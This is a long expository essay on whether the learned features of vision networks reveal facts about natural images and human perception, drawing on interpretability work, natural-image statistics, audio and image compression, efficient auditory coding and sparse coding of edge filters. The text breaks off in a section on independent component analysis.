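# Do the learned features of vision networks reveal facts about natural images and human perception?

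## What the question asks and how it can be tested

A vision network is a computer program that takes in the pixels of an image and returns a judgement about it, most often the name of the object shown. Engineers design the program's structure, but it learns the rules for telling objects apart from a large number of photographs. During this training, its internal units come to respond to particular patterns, such as edges, curves, wheels or patches of fur, which researchers call features. Nobody designed these features, which raises the question of whether they reveal anything about the regularities of photographs, the physical world in front of the camera, or the way people see.

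### From pixels to features

Most of the networks in this literature are convolutional. A convolutional network uses small grids of numbers, called weights, that are each a few pixels across. The program lays a grid over one patch of the image, multiplies each pixel by the weight above it and adds up the products. It repeats this at every position, which gives a map of where the grid's pattern occurs in the image. Negative sums become zero. Many layers also pool, which means they keep one summary value for each small neighbourhood, so that exact position matters less. The next layer applies the same operations to these maps, so its units draw on a larger part of the image and respond to more complicated patterns. The region and pattern that drive a unit are called its receptive field, a term from neuroscience.

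In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) analysed InceptionV1, an image classifier, almost unit by unit. In an early layer they found units that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each takes its input mainly from simpler curve and line units through a 5-by-5 grid of weights. The positive weights trace the shape of the curve, so the unit responds most when short pieces of curve line up along that shape. The curve units feed units for circles and spirals. A car unit several layers later has weights that favour windows at the top of its receptive field and wheels at the bottom.

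Before training, the weights are random numbers and the output is useless. Each training step presents an image, measures the gap between the network's output and a target, and shifts every weight slightly to narrow that gap. The layout chosen by the engineers does not change. In supervised training, people supply the target. ImageNet, the usual training set, is a large collection of labelled web photographs. Turner, Sanchez Giraldo and colleagues give "German shepherd", "birdhouse" and "eggnog" as examples of its labels in *Stimulus- and goal-oriented frameworks for understanding natural vision*. In self-supervised training, the target comes from the images themselves. The network might have to fill in a hidden patch, or produce matching outputs for two crops of the same photograph. A feature that appears under both kinds of training probably does not depend on the labels.

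### The optimistic view and its critics

Olah and colleagues, then a group at OpenAI, wrote that the connections between units seem to form "meaningful algorithms corresponding to facts about the world". For example, the network assembles a dog's head from eyes, snout, fur and tongue, and a car from wheels and windows. They claimed that features are the fundamental unit of a network, that researchers can study them rigorously, and that analogous features form in different networks. If the strongest form of the last claim were true, researchers could draw up something like a periodic table of visual features. Olah and colleagues called all three claims speculative and their evidence for the last one anecdotal. They had seen a couple of low-level features form in several architectures, and again in networks trained on Places365 instead of ImageNet.

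Critics, including the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues, reply that a network can predict what a neuron or a person will do without working the same way, so a good prediction does not show a shared mechanism.

### Two regularities of natural images

A grid of random pixel values almost never looks like a photograph. Photographs share regularities, which vision scientists call natural-image statistics, and two of them matter throughout this subject.

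The power spectrum is the older of the two. One can build any greyscale image by adding together gratings, which are stripes whose brightness rises and falls smoothly, at many orientations and spatial frequencies. Spatial frequency measures how finely the brightness varies: fine texture is high, smooth shading is low. The power at a frequency f is the squared strength of the gratings at that frequency, averaged over orientation. Simoncelli and Olshausen (2001), in *Natural Image Statistics and Neural Representation*, report that many groups have measured it in photographs and found

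P(f) ∝ 1/f^p, with p usually near 2.

In natural images, power drops to about a quarter when spatial frequency doubles. This means that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar brightness, and the similarity fades with distance.

The reason the power falls this way is less settled. A popular explanation is scale invariance, the idea that the world looks statistically alike from near and far. When an image is enlarged by a factor α, the power now at frequency f is the power that was previously at αf. For a power law, that is (αf)^−p = α^−p · f^−p, the old curve times a constant, and only a power law keeps its shape in this way. Others point out that a single sharp edge already has a 1/f² spectrum. Ruderman, and later Lee and Mumford, argued that neither account identifies the cause, which they attributed to the particular spread of sizes and distances among the objects in a scene. Photographs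 can therefore confirm the regularity without showing which physical fact causes it.

The other regularity concerns the outputs of edge-like filters. Their usual mathematical form is the Gabor function, a grating that fades out under a bell-shaped window, which Field (1987), in *Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties*, wrote as

g(x, y) = exp(−[x²/2W² + y²/2L²]) · cos(2πfx + θ),

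where W and L set the width and length of the window, f the spatial frequency, and θ the position of the stripes within the window. Slide such a filter across a photograph and most of its outputs lie close to zero, because most patches contain no contour of the right size and orientation. A few outputs are very large. Their histogram has a sharp peak at zero and much longer tails than a bell curve of the same variance.

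These long tails capture something that the power spectrum misses. Simoncelli and Olshausen show an image of random noise whose power falls off as it does in natural images. It resembles cloud and has no edges or contours. They also flatten the spectrum of a real photograph, and its lines and contours remain plainly visible.

### Efficient coding

The efficient coding hypothesis holds that sensory systems have adapted to represent the statistics of their natural input economically. Barlow (1961), in *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, proposed that the relays between sense organ and brain recode messages to reduce redundancy while losing little information. He defined redundancy as the fraction of a channel's capacity that a message leaves unused, or 1 − H/(CT), where H is the average information in a message, T its average duration and C the channel's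 capacity. Simoncelli and Olshausen describe an experiment in which Kersten asked people to fill in missing pixels in an image with four bits per pixel. Kersten estimated from their correct guesses that a pixel holds about 1.4 bits of information, so roughly 65% of the four bits would be redundant. Much of the later work tried to explain the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes. Its simple cells respond to small, oriented patterns within a limited band of spatial frequencies. Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, tried to derive these response properties from natural images by sparse coding, which describes each image with as few active elements as possible.

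Efficient coding is still a hypothesis, and it is incomplete. It concerns how economically a system represents information, but not which information an animal needs. Simoncelli and Olshausen consider its most serious weakness to be that it ignores both the animal's task and how neurons could carry out the coding. *Redundancy reduction revisited* argues that the original proposal was right to draw attention to redundancy but put too much weight on compression and on saving neurons. Training a classifier rewards correct labels whether or not the network represents images economically, and Turner and colleagues note that a model aimed only at recognising objects will not necessarily reduce redundancy. If a classifier's features resemble those of V1, efficient coding is therefore one of several possible reasons.

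### Three claims that sound alike

When someone writes that a feature reveals a fact about vision or about the world, they may mean any of the following:

1. the feature reflects a regularity of the training images;
2. that regularity holds in the physical world;
3. human vision uses the regularity too.

A feature can fit its training images closely and still be a poor guide to the world. ImageNet requires a network to tell apart about a hundred kinds of dog, and Olah and colleagues found that InceptionV1 had developed many units for dog heads and other parts of dogs. The share of dog units far overstates how much of the visible world consists of dogs, because the people who assembled ImageNet chose to include so many kinds.

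A network's use of a feature also doesn't show that people use it. Turner and colleagues point out that people overlook many small changes to an image that alter a network's response. A faint pattern that recurs throughout the training photographs might help the network name objects without any viewer noticing it. Even a real regularity may matter to one visual system and not to another. Barlow's example was the frog, which responds to a small moving object by turning, hopping and snapping. People have no category that matches what a frog will snap at, although both encounter flies.

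Confirming a fact is also different from discovering one. Physiologists had described oriented cells in V1 long before anyone trained a network on ImageNet, so finding edge filters in a network's early layers shows that training can arrive at something already known. A discovery would start with an unexpected feature and lead to a measurement that nobody had thought to make. Olah and colleagues offered one candidate, units that respond to fine detail on one side of their receptive field and coarse variation on the other, and described them as perhaps a small success of this kind. Matches to existing findings that are noticed only afterward deserve less credit, because a network has thousands of units and the vision science literature is so large that some unit is bound to resemble something in it.

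### What can produce a feature

Learned features may reflect the surfaces, lighting and overlapping objects in a scene, but they may also reflect the camera and the photographer's choices. Lenses blur backgrounds, and photographers choose a subject and tend to put it in the middle. Field used six scenes from England and Greece, shot on monochrome film. He deliberately left out buildings and roads, and warned that the sample might be biased. Photographs also differ from what reaches the eye. Reinagel and Zador recorded where people looked in natural images and found, according to Simoncelli and Olshausen, that the correlation between neighbouring points falls off faster around those places than elsewhere.

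Changing the labels, or the task more generally, can change the learned features even when the kind of image stays the same. Turner and colleagues describe work by Geisler's group in which filters learned for picking out the foreground lined up parallel or perpendicular to surface boundaries. Filters learned for identifying image patches had less sharply divided orientations and looked more like those in V1.

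Architecture also shapes the features. A convolutional layer applies the same grid of weights across the whole image, so it responds to a pattern the same way wherever the pattern appears, whatever the training photographs contain. The number of units matters too. One unit in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues stress that it does not respond to some subtle quality that cats and cars share. They suspect that the network packs more features into a layer than the layer has units. This unit's mix of responses therefore does not reveal a fact about the world. The training procedure also affects the features, through the random starting weights and any changes engineers make to the images. Engineers often flip photographs left to right at random, which makes a pattern and its mirror image equally common in training even if they are not equally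 common in the world.

### Three tests

Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that the units they studied detect curves. They synthesised images that strongly activate the units, found photographs that do the same, tested the units on artificial curves, rotated the stimuli, examined the weights that build the units, traced how later units use them, and set weights by hand to imitate them. This is strong evidence, but it concerns only what the units respond to and how the wiring produces those responses. It does not explain why training produced the units. Three further tests bear on that question and on whether the result extends beyond the network.

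A data control retrains the same network on altered images to see whether the feature changes. If the feature survives after the regularity thought to produce it has been removed, something else produced it. Turner and colleagues report a similar test, using networks fitted to the responses of retinal ganglion cells, which carry the eye's output to the brain. A network fitted to responses to natural movies reproduced several of the retina's more complex computations, but one fitted to responses to white noise did not. This is not a clean data control, because the responses the network had to match changed along with the images. Proper data controls have a similar weakness, since it is hard to change one property of a photograph without changing others.

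An untrained control repeats the same measurement on a network with random weights to show what the architecture produces by itself. Work from before ImageNet shows why this control is needed. Several groups had derived filters like those of V1 from the correlations between pixels, but Simoncelli and Olshausen observe that these derivations worked only with extra constraints, such as limiting each filter to a small area. Part of the resemblance to V1 therefore came from the constraints rather than the images.

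An independent check measures the claimed regularity directly in images, people or animals, without using the network. Laughlin's 1981 study of the fly is a good example. He measured the range of contrasts in the fly's surroundings and compared it with how a large cell in the fly's visual system turns contrast into voltage. A cell with a limited range of responses conveys the most information if it uses every response level equally often, so its response should rise steeply over common contrasts and level off over rare ones. The cell's measured response approximately matched this prediction. Photographs alone are not always enough to test claims about the physical world, so Maloney, studying colour, examined the reflectances of natural surfaces instead. Claims about people require experiments on people. Geisler and colleagues measured how the orientations of nearby edges are related in natural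 images, and used the result to predict how well observers would detect a contour.

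## What audio and image compression reveal about hearing and sight

Music and photographs can be sent over the internet in files far smaller than the original recordings because engineers built facts about human hearing and sight into the software that compresses them. Compression is a good first case because we know how those facts got into the software. An MP3 file sounds acceptable because, in human hearing, loud sounds hide quieter ones of similar pitch. The code that plays the file multiplies and adds numbers, so reading the code alone would not fully explain why the result sounds right.

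Explaining a vision network may be a similar job. Its weights determine exactly how it turns pixels into a label, but knowing the weights does not explain why they work on photographs, or why the features they produce should mean anything to a human viewer. Chapman (2025), in a chapter on image classifiers in his book *Better without AI*, argues that these networks are powerful because they check in parallel for a vast number of simple, shallow patterns. If he is right, each pattern may be easy to describe, but explaining why photographs contain so many shallow patterns that correlate with the right label is harder and requires studying photographs.

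### How an MP3 encoder uses facts about the ear

Digital audio stores a sound as a long list of numbers, each recording the air pressure at one instant. At 48,000 numbers a second and 16 bits each, one channel takes 768 kilobits per second. Brandenburg's *MP3 and AAC Explained* gives MP3's intended rate as around 128 kilobits per second for both stereo channels, a twelfth of the original. MIT Technology Review's *MP3 Software* (2001) gave a similar ratio, with a 50-megabyte file shrinking to about five megabytes.

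The saving has two sources, which Brandenburg, Faller and colleagues call redundancy and irrelevancy in *Perceptual Coding of High-Quality Digital Audio*. Redundancy, much as Barlow used the word, is information that the encoder would otherwise store more than once. Irrelevancy is information that no listener would miss. Because redundancy depends on the statistics of sounds and irrelevancy depends on human hearing, a full explanation of the format has to cover both.

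An audio encoder first uses a filter bank to split the sound into frequency bands. MP3 splits it into 32 bands and each of those into 18 narrower ones, for a total of 576. Each resulting number describes how strong one of these narrow bands is over a few hundredths of a second.

Next, a perceptual model estimates how much noise each part of the spectrum can carry before a listener notices. The estimate depends on the threshold in quiet, which is the faintest tone people can hear in silence at each frequency, and on masking, in which one sound raises the threshold for detecting another. Masking is strongest within a critical band, a range of frequencies that the inner ear analyses more or less together. Brandenburg and colleagues estimate that these bands are about 70 Hz wide for low sounds and about a quarter of an octave wide for higher ones. Masking also extends further upward in frequency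 than downward, so noise just below a loud tone is easier to hear than noise just above it.

The MPEG standard, to which MP3 belongs, describes two example models. In the simpler one, according to *Psychoacoustic Models for Perceptual Audio Coding*, the encoder calculates separate masking thresholds for tone-like and noise-like components, spreads each to neighbouring frequencies, and combines the results with the threshold in quiet into a single curve. It then works out a signal-to-mask ratio for each of the 32 bands, which is the signal's level minus the curve's, in decibels.

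This ratio determines how many bits a band needs. To save space the encoder rounds each number to one of a limited set of levels, and the rounding errors sound like noise. One more bit doubles the number of levels and halves the errors, which lowers the noise by 20 log₁₀ 2, or about 6 dB. The number of bits b must therefore satisfy

b ≥ SMR / 6.02,

where SMR is the signal-to-mask ratio. Suppose that the signal in some band lies at 60 dB and the masking curve at 40 dB. The ratio is 20 dB, and 20/6.02 is about 3.3, so the band needs four bits. With four bits the noise sits about 24 dB below the signal, safely under the curve. Three bits would leave it only 18 dB below the signal, 2 dB too loud. A band whose signal lies entirely under the curve needs no bits at all.

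How well a sound masks noise depends on the kind of sound as well as its level. Brandenburg and colleagues report that encoders assume noise must be about 30 dB below a tone for the tone to mask it, but only about 6 dB below a noise-like sound. By the rule above, a band containing a tone needs five bits, while an equally strong band of noise needs one. The researchers attribute this difference to the central nervous system, beyond the cochlea, the spiral organ of the inner ear that separates sound by frequency. Studying the sounds alone would not explain why the tone needs five times as many bits as the noise.

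MP3 encoders usually reach the same goal by trial and error instead of assigning a fixed number of bits to each band. Brandenburg describes two nested loops. The inner loop rounds the values more coarsely until the data fit the available space, using a code that gives short codewords to common values. The outer loop compares the noise in each band with the amount the perceptual model allows, and rounds more finely wherever there is too much. At low bit rates it can be impossible to meet both limits, and the loops would run forever, so engineers add stopping rules and tune the perceptual model separately for each rate.

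### What one could learn about the ear from the codec

An engineer who knew nothing about hearing could learn something about it from an MP3 encoder, but would also draw some wrong conclusions, for example from its filter bank. Brandenburg and colleagues recount that many early designers split sound into bands like those of the ear, which handled masking well but removed redundancy poorly. Later designs use narrow bands of equal width and group them into ear-like bands only to calculate masking. The filter bank is therefore a poor model of the cochlea, even though it looks more like one than any other part of the encoder, because engineers chose its shape to suit the statistics of music.

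The player reveals even less about hearing. The standard fixes the file format and the decoder but leaves the encoder to whoever builds it, so a decoder needs no model of masking. That knowledge is stored only in the file, as the step sizes the encoder set for that piece of music. A vision network could resemble the decoder, with weights that work because of regularities that no single weight describes.

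A codec's failures can reveal more about hearing than its successes. Brandenburg and colleagues encoded Suzanne Vega's song "Tom's Diner", which is nearly identical in both stereo channels, with a single-channel coder, and it sounded good. When they used a separate copy of the coder for each channel, at twice the total bit rate, it sounded much worse. The rounding noise now differed between left and right, so it seemed to come from a wide area while Vega's voice stayed in the middle. Listeners use differences between the ears to locate sounds, and this allowed them to hear noise that the voice would otherwise have masked. The coder modeled masking accurately for one channel but did not account for this effect of hearing with two ears.

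Timing caused a similar problem. A loud sound strongly masks sounds that follow it for at least 10 milliseconds and weakly masks them for up to 200, but it masks sounds that came before it for no more than about 5. Rounding errors add noise across the whole stretch of time the encoder analyses at once. When a castanet strikes near the end of a stretch, the noise begins too early for the strike to hide it, and listeners hear a faint smear before the click. Encoders now switch to shorter stretches around sudden sounds.

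Brandenburg and colleagues add that commercial encoders usually make little use of the threshold in quiet. The listener controls the volume, so an encoder's designers cannot predict how loud the music will be. Image compression has the same problem with viewing distance.

### JPEG's table as a coarse curve of contrast sensitivity

JPEG, the usual format for photographs on the web, divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. It describes each block as a sum of 64 patterns of stripes and checks, from uniform grey to the finest checkerboard that fits. The encoder divides the strength of each pattern by a step size from a table and rounds the result to the nearest whole number. The decoder multiplies that number by the same step size.

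The JPEG standard of 1992 includes an example table for brightness. Its top row covers vertical stripes from the coarsest to the finest:

16, 11, 10, 16, 24, 40, 51, 61.

A pattern with a strength of 23 in the third position is stored as 2, because 23/10 rounds to 2, and the decoder restores a strength of 20. In the last position, 23/61 rounds to 0, so the pattern disappears from the picture.

Small steps preserve detail, so the inverse of the step sizes can be read as a rough contrast sensitivity function, the curve that shows how little contrast a person needs to see stripes at each spatial frequency. The inferred sensitivity peaks at the third position and falls to about a sixth of its peak at the finest stripes. Human sensitivity also peaks at middling frequencies and drops steeply for fine detail. The two match because the table was derived from tests of what viewers could see. A second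 table, for colour, has much larger steps, which reach 99 by the fifth position in its top row. People see fine variations in colour less well than those in brightness.

The table is still a poor substitute for measuring human vision. The eye's sensitivity depends on the number of stripes per degree of visual angle, whereas the table counts stripes per pixel. The third position corresponds to one light-dark cycle every eight pixels. At a viewing distance where 32 pixels span one degree, that is 4 cycles per degree, close to where human sensitivity peaks. At twice that distance, the same stripes have 8 cycles per degree. The table can therefore match the human curve at only one viewing distance, which cannot be determined from the table alone.

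The table also doesn't account for visual masking. A small error that stands out in a clear sky may vanish in grass, but a standard JPEG file applies one set of quantization steps to every block. The table's absolute values are not visibility thresholds either. The quality setting in most software scales the whole table, so the numbers in a particular file also depend on how small someone wanted the file to be.

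### How facts about people could enter a vision network

The comparison between codecs and networks is weak because the designers of MP3 and JPEG used the results of listening and viewing experiments, and nobody gives an ordinary classifier such results. Engineers do, however, use people's judgements to calibrate some learned measures of how alike two images look. A classifier's training rewards the right label even when the label depends on a cue too faint for people to see. If the classifier's features still resemble human perception, either its training supplied facts about perception indirectly or the resemblance has another cause.

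Labels are the most obvious way for information about human perception to enter a vision network. People chose the categories in ImageNet and decided which photographs belonged to them, so the labels contain information about which differences people can see and care to name. But a label specifies only the answer, and the network can use any cue in the pixels to reach it. *Towards Human-Understandable Visual Explanations* (2021) raises this problem for methods that highlight the features behind a network's prediction. The network may use fine detail that people cannot perceive, so the highlighted features may mean nothing to them. This suggests that labels convey human categories much more effectively than human perceptual thresholds. Self-supervised training, which uses no labels, provides a partial test.

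Photographers' choices might teach a network more about human eyesight. Photographers choose subjects they can see, focus on them and delete pictures in which they are hard to make out, so the surviving photographs favour objects that are large and distinct enough for a human viewer. This selection is well established, but the idea that it teaches a network anything specific about human eyesight is only a conjecture. One way to test it would be to train the same network on footage from cameras that record continuously, with nobody choosing the shots.

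Cameras and file formats are the most direct route by which human vision shapes a network's training data. Colour cameras record red, green and blue because human eyes have three kinds of cone, and the cameras block the ultraviolet light that bees can see. Camera software usually spaces brightness levels more closely in dark tones, where people notice smaller differences. JPEG then discards detail according to its quantization table. The photographs in ImageNet are JPEG files, so a network trained on them receives only images that have already passed through a crude model of human vision.

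These facts are in the pixels, because engineers put them there, but their effect on the learned features is much less certain. JPEG weakens cues that people would barely notice, but a strong fine pattern survives even a step of 61. Engineers also usually shrink photographs before training. If they halve the width and height, the stripes that JPEG rounded most heavily become too fine for the smaller image to hold, and coarser stripes become the finest ones left. If a trained network were less sensitive to fine stripes than to middling ones, as people are, the cause might be JPEG, or it might be the low power of fine detail in natural images, even uncompressed ones. Retraining on uncompressed images from the camera's sensor would help to separate these explanations.

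The remaining possibility is that the network and the human visual system resemble each other because they adapted to the same world. Animals evolved among overlapping objects, shadows and textures, and photographs record the same things. The network would then need no information about people to resemble them. Two systems with similar problems and similar input would arrive at similar solutions, as the efficient coding hypothesis suggests. Only this explanation predicts that changing the statistics of the natural input, and nothing else, should make the network less like a person. Hearing researchers have tested that prediction more thoroughly than the comparison with codecs might suggest.

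### Auditory filters from an efficient code

Each fibre in the auditory nerve responds best to a particular frequency, and physiologists have measured the shape and width of these filters in animals. Smith and Lewicki (2006), in *Efficient auditory coding*, tried to derive the filters from sounds alone. They described a sound x(t) as a sum of brief events:

x(t) = Σᵢ sᵢ φₘ₍ᵢ₎(t − τᵢ) + ε(t).

Here φₘ is one of a set of short waveforms called kernels. Event i occurs at time τᵢ with strength sᵢ, m(i) is the index of its kernel, and ε(t) is the part of the sound that the events don't capture. An encoding procedure represents the sound with few events, and learning then adjusts the kernels' shapes so that the events capture more of it. *Neurobiology* (2006), a commentary in the same journal, explains the reasoning: if the auditory code is efficient, the code that requires the least activity should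 predict the form of the ear's filters.

After training on natural sounds, the kernels closely resembled filters measured in the cochlea, and their bandwidth increased with frequency much as it does in auditory nerve fibres. The code represented sounds more efficiently than conventional methods. Smith and Lewicki (2004), in *Learning Efficient Auditory Codes Using Spikes Predicts Cochlear Filters*, had already presented the method as an advance on a 2002 study by Lewicki, which explained many of the cochlea's filtering properties but not how nerve impulses could carry the code.

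The learning procedure used no measurements of the ear, so the resemblance is better evidence than anything in MP3 that the ear and the filters reflect the same world of sounds. Lewicki's earlier study also varied the training sounds, which is close to a data control. Filters optimised for animal calls alone each covered a long stretch of time and a narrow range of frequencies. Filters optimised for non-biological sounds such as rain were short at high frequencies and long at low ones. Only the combination gave filters that scaled with frequency as those of the auditory nerve do. The result therefore depends on the sounds, as the efficient coding hypothesis requires, but it also depends on how the researcher mixes them. Nobody knows in what proportions the ancestors of mammals heard rain and calls.

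Smith and Lewicki found that kernels trained on speech also resembled the ear's filters, and suggested that speech may have adapted to what the mammalian ear can encode. This would reverse the usual direction of influence, in which hearing adapts to sound. The statistics of rain sounds don't depend on listeners, but people produce speech to be heard, just as they take photographs to be seen. A system trained on either might therefore learn facts about people as well as the physical world. Stilp and Assgari (2015) object that the analyses of speech used only American English, a narrow base for a conclusion about speech in general.

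### Pitch in networks with altered sounds and altered ears

Pitch provides a stronger test. A waveform that repeats 200 times a second has a fundamental frequency of 200 Hz and contains energy at multiples of it, such as 200, 400 and 600 Hz. These multiples are called harmonics and are numbered from the lowest up. People can tell apart two notes with slightly different fundamentals when the low-numbered harmonics are present, but do much worse when only high-numbered ones remain. The traditional explanation is the anatomy of the ear, whose filters separate low harmonics and blur high ones together.

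Saddler, Gonzalez and McDermott (2021), in *Deep neural network models reveal interplay of peripheral coding and stimulus statistics*, asked how much of this depends on the ear and how much on the sounds people hear. They made 2.1 million 50-millisecond clips of speech and musical instruments against real background noise, and used 80% of them for training. A detailed simulation of the cochlea turned each clip into the firing rates of 100 nerve fibres at 1,000 moments. The researchers trained 400 convolutional network designs to assign each clip to one of 700 fundamental frequencies between 80 and 1,000 Hz, spaced a sixteenth of a semitone apart, and concentrated on the ten most accurate designs.

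They tested these ten on simulated versions of five classic listening experiments. The networks reproduced the main human result in all five, and in most of them the size of the effects too. None of the test sounds had appeared in training, and nobody had fitted the networks to human data. The agreement was not perfect. For example, the networks needed the fifth harmonic or a lower one to discriminate well, while people can do so with a somewhat higher one. Across all 400 designs, the more accurate networks also behaved more like people in four of the five experiments, so architecture alone doesn't account for the resemblance.

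Saddler and colleagues then changed the training sounds. Speech and music have more energy at low frequencies than at high ones. When the researchers filtered out low frequencies and retrained the networks, the advantage of low-numbered harmonics became much weaker. They also trained networks on synthetic tones that, on average, had more energy at high frequencies than at low ones. These networks did well with high-numbered harmonics and badly with low-numbered ones, the reverse of what people do. Their thresholds correlated with human thresholds at −0.98.

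To narrow down which property of natural sounds was responsible, the researchers trained networks on synthetic tones that matched natural sounds only in the mean and covariance of their spectra. These networks also behaved like people. Much of what matters about natural sounds for this result must therefore lie in those statistics, not in melodies, words or anything else the tones lacked.

People hear the pitch of a note even when its fundamental is missing, as happens over telephones with poor bass. How well the networks did this depended on the background noise in their training too. Networks trained in heavy noise had thresholds below 1% when the lowest harmonic present was anywhere from the second to the fifth. With little or no noise in training, thresholds rose sharply once the lowest harmonic was above the second. Noise often masks the lowest harmonics, so a network trained in it can't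 rely on them alone.

Changing the width of the simulated ear's cochlear filters made surprisingly little difference. Halving it improved the best thresholds only from 0.32% to 0.27%, and doubling it had no significant effect. In both cases performance still deteriorated at around the sixth harmonic, as it did with normal filters. This is hard to reconcile with the traditional explanation, in which filter width sets the limit. The timing of nerve impulses mattered much more. The simulated fibres normally fire in step with a sound wave up to about 3,000 Hz. Lowering that limit to 1,000 Hz or less made discrimination worse and less human-like, while raising it to 6,000 or 9,000 Hz changed little.

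These experiments favour the idea that human pitch perception is adapted to natural sounds, but they manipulate only networks, because no one can raise a child on sounds with inverted spectra. Only networks trained under natural conditions reproduce the thresholds of ordinary listeners, which leaves open whether people acquire the adaptation through evolution or experience. Networks trained only on music had better thresholds than networks trained only on speech, and Saddler and colleagues think the likely reason is that the synthetic test tones resemble instrument notes more than speech. The result may therefore not help explain why musicians have better thresholds than other people, or show that experience is responsible.

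*Questions and controversies surrounding the perception and neural coding of pitch*, a later review, treats the study as support for an older proposal that the statistics of periodic sounds such as voiced speech explain many aspects of pitch. It credits the study with adding quantitative comparisons to human performance. The more recent *Task-optimized models of sensory uncertainty reproduce human confidence judgments* keeps the same basic design. It trains networks to estimate pitch from 50-millisecond clips and puts a simulated cochlea in front of them, with the timing limit at 3,000 Hz, but the networks produce a probability for each possible fundamental frequency instead of a single answer.

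That built-in cochlea, the part of the design closest to an MP3 encoder, affected the results. When Saddler and colleagues replaced it with 100 filters learned from raw sound, the filters tended to settle on lower frequencies than the ear's. Human-like behaviour declined in two of the five experiments, and the networks could extract little pitch information from high-numbered harmonics. Smith and Lewicki's learned filters did resemble the ear's, but they were trained to represent the whole sound. Estimating pitch is a much narrower task, and only one of many that the cochlea serves. Most vision networks likewise receive pixels without a simulated eye, and training on a single task, such as naming objects, may not be enough for them to learn eye-like processing.

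## Edge filters in the first layer

Networks that start from raw pixels learn one kind of filter that physiologists had already found in the visual system. When displayed as small pictures, many first-layer filters of a network trained on photographs show a few parallel light and dark stripes that fade out towards the edges of the picture. These filters look much like Gabor functions, the gratings under a bell-shaped window that Field used to analyse photographs. Like the simple cells of V1, they respond most to an edge or line at one angle.

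Bell and Sejnowski (1997), in *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters*, took up Barlow and Tolhurst's 1992 question of why we have edge detectors. Barlow's answer was that edges are suspicious coincidences, because many pixels along an edge change brightness together far more often than chance would predict. A full explanation also has to specify which coincidences matter, and the obvious candidate is wrong.

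### Why correlations between pixels are not enough

The obvious candidate is the correlation between pairs of pixels. Take two neighbouring pixels with brightness x₁ and x₂, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and let r be their correlation. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the weighted sum of the pixels that varies most, with the squared weights adding up to 1, and then the sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first. The answers here are

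(x₁ + x₂)/√2, with variance 1 + r, and (x₁ − x₂)/√2, with variance 1 − r.

The first principal component of a pair of pixels measures their overall brightness, and the second measures the contrast between them. If the correlation between the pixels is 0.8, the first component accounts for 90% of the variance.

Now take a long row of pixels, and join its ends into a ring so that no pixel is special. If the statistics are the same everywhere, the covariance of two pixels depends only on the distance d between them, and we can write it as c(d). A set of weights is a principal component if multiplying it by the covariances gives back the same weights times a constant. A wave that fits a whole number of cycles into the ring passes this test. At pixel j,

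Σ_d c(d) cos(ω(j − d)) = cos(ωj) · Σ_d c(d) cos(ωd).

The sine terms cancel because c(d) is the same in both directions. The last sum does not depend on j, so it only rescales the wave, and it equals the power at the wave's frequency. The same argument works in two dimensions. The principal components of images with uniform statistics are therefore gratings that cover the whole image, ranked by power. Because the covariances are the same across the image, they do not produce small filters.

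Olshausen and Field computed the principal components of 8-by-8 patches of natural scenes, and the great majority did not resemble any known receptive field in the cortex. The first few were oriented, but only because they combine a few low frequencies. This was a problem for earlier models of V1, many of which strengthened connections between units that were active together. In a linear network, such a rule performs principal component analysis.

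PCA is also only one of many ways to remove correlations. Divide the sum and the difference of the two pixels by their standard deviations, and the results are uncorrelated with equal variance. They remain so under any rotation, which means that one can mix them in endless ways without bringing the correlation back. With r at 0.8, a rotation by 45 degrees gives

1.49x₁ − 0.75x₂ and 1.49x₂ − 0.75x₁.

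Each output is now one pixel minus part of its neighbour. In a full image, the corresponding filter is a single bright pixel with a dark surround. Bell and Sejnowski note that such filters roughly resemble cells in the retina and in the relay between the eye and the cortex. Correlations are thus consistent with gratings as wide as the image, spots one pixel wide and many filters in between. These include edge filters, but the correlations give no reason to prefer them.

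Pairwise correlations determine only the power spectrum, which gives the strength of each grating but not its phase, the position of its stripes. An edge consists of gratings of many frequencies whose stripes all line up at one place, and the power spectrum doesn't show whether they do. Any method that finds edges must therefore use higher-order structure, meaning statistics beyond pairwise covariances.

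### Sparse coding

Olshausen and Field used the long tails of filter outputs. They described each image patch I(x, y) as a sum of learned patterns φᵢ, each multiplied by a coefficient aᵢ, and looked for the patterns and coefficients that minimise

E = Σ [I(x, y) − Σᵢ aᵢφᵢ(x, y)]² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ/σ).

The first term adds up the squared errors over all pixels, so it is small when the patterns rebuild the patch accurately. The second term is the sparsity penalty. The function S converts each coefficient into a penalty, σ sets the scale on which a coefficient counts as large, and λ sets how much accuracy can be traded for sparsity. One choice of S was log(1 + x²). With σ = 1, two coefficients of 1 have the same sum of squares as a single coefficient of √2, but their values of S add up to 2 log 2, or about 1.39, while the single coefficient gives log 3, or about 1.10. The penalty therefore favours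 descriptions that use a few strong patterns over many weak ones.

Learning alternates between two steps. The program first finds the coefficients that minimise E for each patch, with the patterns held fixed. It then shifts the patterns slightly to reduce the remaining error, averaged over many patches. The program also keeps adjusting the overall strength of each pattern. Otherwise, the patterns could grow while the coefficients shrank, which would lower the penalty without making the code sparser.

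Olshausen and Field trained their model on ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest. They first filtered the photographs to flatten the power spectrum, because squared error would otherwise give most weight to low frequencies. After about 400,000 presentations of 16-by-16 patches, nearly all of the 192 patterns occupied a small area, had a single orientation and covered a limited band of frequencies. Simple cells share these properties, but they cover a wider band, about 1.5 octaves (doublings of frequency) compared with an average of 1.1 for the patterns. They are also more elongated, about twice as long as they are wide, while the patterns were on average 1.3 times as long as they were wide.

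### Independent components and the cells of V1

Bell and Sejnowski started from independence instead of sparsity. They assumed that each patch x is a mixture of hidden causes s, so that x = As, and looked for filters W whose outputs u = Wx recover those causes. Their method, independent component analysis (ICA), requires the probability of any combination of outputs to equal the product of their separate probabilities. This is much stricter than requiring zero correlation. Two outputs can be uncorrelated and still tend to be large in magnitude at the same time, so that the size of one helps predict the size of the other.

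Requiring independence determines which rotation to use, provided that the causes do not follow a bell curve. Adding independent quantities generally brings the result closer to a bell curve, so a filter that mixes several causes has a more bell-shaped output than a filter that isolates one. If the causes do follow a bell curve, every rotation is equally good and ICA cannot determine which one is right.

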